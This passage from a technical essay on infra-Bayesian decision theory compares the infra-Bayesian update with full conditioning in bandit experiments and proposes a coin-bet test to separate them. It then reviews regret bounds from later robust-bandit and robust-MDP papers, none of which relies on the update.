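A greedy Bayesian's choice depends on whether it assigns a risky world a probability above 4 percent. The higher-reward arm yields 0.4 more per pull but loses an extra 10 on average if the world is risky, so these balance at a probability of 0.04. A Bayesian with a prior of 0.05 would start out as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment therefore shows that worst-case choice protects an agent from a prior that badly underestimates a danger, but gives up a lot of reward when the danger is rare.

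The results show no benefit from the update. In a safe world, both arms are worth at least 0.3 per pull, and in a risky world neither is worth more than 0.3. The risky world is therefore always the worst case under full conditioning, until a catastrophe rules out the safe one. Offsets do not change this, because the loss from one catastrophe exceeds the total reward possible in 100 rounds, so no policy does better in the risky world than in the safe one. With either update rule, the agent acts like a Bayesian that is certain the world is risky.

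### A test that would separate the rules

None of these experiments compares the infra-Bayesian update with full conditioning on a task where they lead to different choices. The earlier bet on two coins would be such a task. In each episode, an adversary would secretly set the second coin's bias before the fair coin lands. Both agents would start each episode with the same credal set and the same plan to bet however the fair coin lands.

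After seeing the fair coin, the agent that uses full conditioning would keep its 0.4 every time and earn exactly 400 over 1,000 episodes. The infra-Bayesian agent would bet and earn about 500, whatever biases the adversary chose. Chance would typically move that total by about 16, so the gap of about 100 would be easy to see. The experiment should also include an agent that fixes its policy in advance and never updates. If the program works, the infra-Bayesian agent should make exactly the same choices as this fixed-policy agent.

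A second version could let the adversary choose the bias after seeing the fair coin. If the agents still assumed the adversary chose beforehand, the infra-Bayesian agent would keep betting and could earn nothing, while the agent that uses full conditioning would still earn 400. This version would measure how much the infra-Bayesian agent loses by staying consistent with a plan based on a wrong model.

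The program would need to handle episodes in which an observation comes before the choice. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step decisions as a priority for future work. Their program also handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses.

### What learning theory asks for

Kosoy argued for the update on the grounds that regret bounds in learning theory are evaluated from the point of view of the prior. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* defines a policy's regret under a hypothesis as the difference between its worst-case expected loss and that of the best policy for that hypothesis. A class of hypotheses is learnable if, for some family of policies, regret under every hypothesis in the class goes to zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Both definitions apply to whole policies and don't require the agent to revise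 its beliefs in any particular way.

A simple learner can do this by updating only a running average of each arm's loss. Suppose each hypothesis assigns every arm its own credal set of results, and an adversary picks a distribution from that set in each round. The learner pulls the arm with the lowest average loss so far and tries the others less and less often. The adversary can make a bad arm look good for a while, but the learner switches once that arm's average loss rises above another's. In the long run, the learner's average loss is no higher than the best arm's worst case.

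The update is more naturally used to compute the infra-Bayes-optimal policy, which minimizes the average of each hypothesis's worst-case loss, weighted by a prior. If a countable class of hypotheses is learnable and the prior gives each one nonzero weight, this policy learns the class. But finding the policy is usually intractable, so theorists mostly look for policies that are easier to compute and have low regret.

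This kind of regret is also more lenient than the one in the experiments, because it compares the agent with the best guaranteed value instead of the best policy for the true environment. In the bandit with changing probabilities, the best guarantee is 0.4 per round, so an agent that always pulls arm 2 has no regret in the long run. By the standard of Aryal and colleagues, the same agent's regret can grow by 0.3 every round.

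An agent with more hypotheses would have to do better. Suppose one hypothesis is that arm 1 always pays with probability at least 0.6. If that is true, an agent with low regret under every hypothesis must eventually average about 0.6 or more. The agent in the experiment never learned to switch because its only hypothesis allowed arm 1's payout to drop at any time.

### Whether the regret bounds use the update

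In 2021, Kosoy told Filan that the project had specific regret bounds only for toy settings. Three later works prove much stronger bounds, but none uses the infra-Bayesian update.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but nobody can predict how they will divide them between the beach and the cinema. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the average results so far. It selects the hypothesis with the best guaranteed value and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the results narrow the set enough. It is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. Its regret after N rounds grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors.

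Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, get their forecasts from a prediction market. Each hypothesis bets against the market's forecast and gains wealth if it predicts better. An additional bettor profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. A separate rule keeps the hypotheses whose total disagreement with past forecasts is small enough, then uses them and the current forecast to choose actions, balancing immediate reward against information. The bettors' wealth plays a similar role to the weights in a prior, but a hypothesis's wealth depends on how well it predicts, whereas its new weight in the infra-Bayesian theorem on priors depends on how much was at stake for the agent.

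The method also covers episodes with many steps, by treating a policy for the whole episode as a single action and everything that happens during it as a single observation. The agent therefore commits to a policy at the start of each episode and does not need to revise its belief partway through. For robust Markov decision processes, in which an adversary chooses among the allowed distributions at every change of state, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew as the number of episodes to the power 2/3. However, the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

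*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case in which the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball and a hypothesis constrains the average outcome by linear equations. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that grows to cover the combinations of action and average outcome it has encountered. The algorithm's first version had regret of order T^(2/3) after T rounds, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved this to about √T.

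Small extensions of the problem are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve them in polynomial time unless P = NP. One extension replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. Finding the action with the best guarantee is then NP-hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis, so a better update rule would not help.

All three works can do without offsets partly because, in their models, the adversary chooses anew in every round and a hypothesis limits its choices in the same way whatever happened earlier. Each hypothesis is therefore rectangular from one round to the next, and what the agent would have earned after other results does not affect which action has the best guarantee now. A prior over several hypotheses can make the off-event payoff matter again, because the hypotheses' new weights may depend on it. These algorithms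 avoid that by using confidence sets, market wealth or an ellipsoid instead of a prior.

### Whether learning needs the rule

This record is consistent with Kosoy's doubt that a good update rule was necessary. Kosoy now says it is unclear how much more general than credal sets beliefs need to be, and that the work on learning suggests a class even narrower than credal sets.

Kosoy has also conjectured that a simplified rule that forgets everything except the current state would lose little. The results for robust Markov decision processes give this some support. Within each episode, Appel and Kosoy consider only policies that depend on the current state and the number of steps taken, and these are enough for their regret bound. Forgetting the earlier history is harmless when the adversary chooses separately at every step, because the current state and the time then determine what can still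 happen.

Forgetting harms the agent in the bet on two coins because one unknown bias links the two branches. An agent that remembers only that the fair coin landed heads would refuse the bet and do 0.1 worse per episode than its best plan, so its regret would grow linearly with the number of episodes. It could avoid this without the infra-Bayesian update by choosing a whole policy before each episode, but the number of policies to compare grows quickly with the number of possible results.
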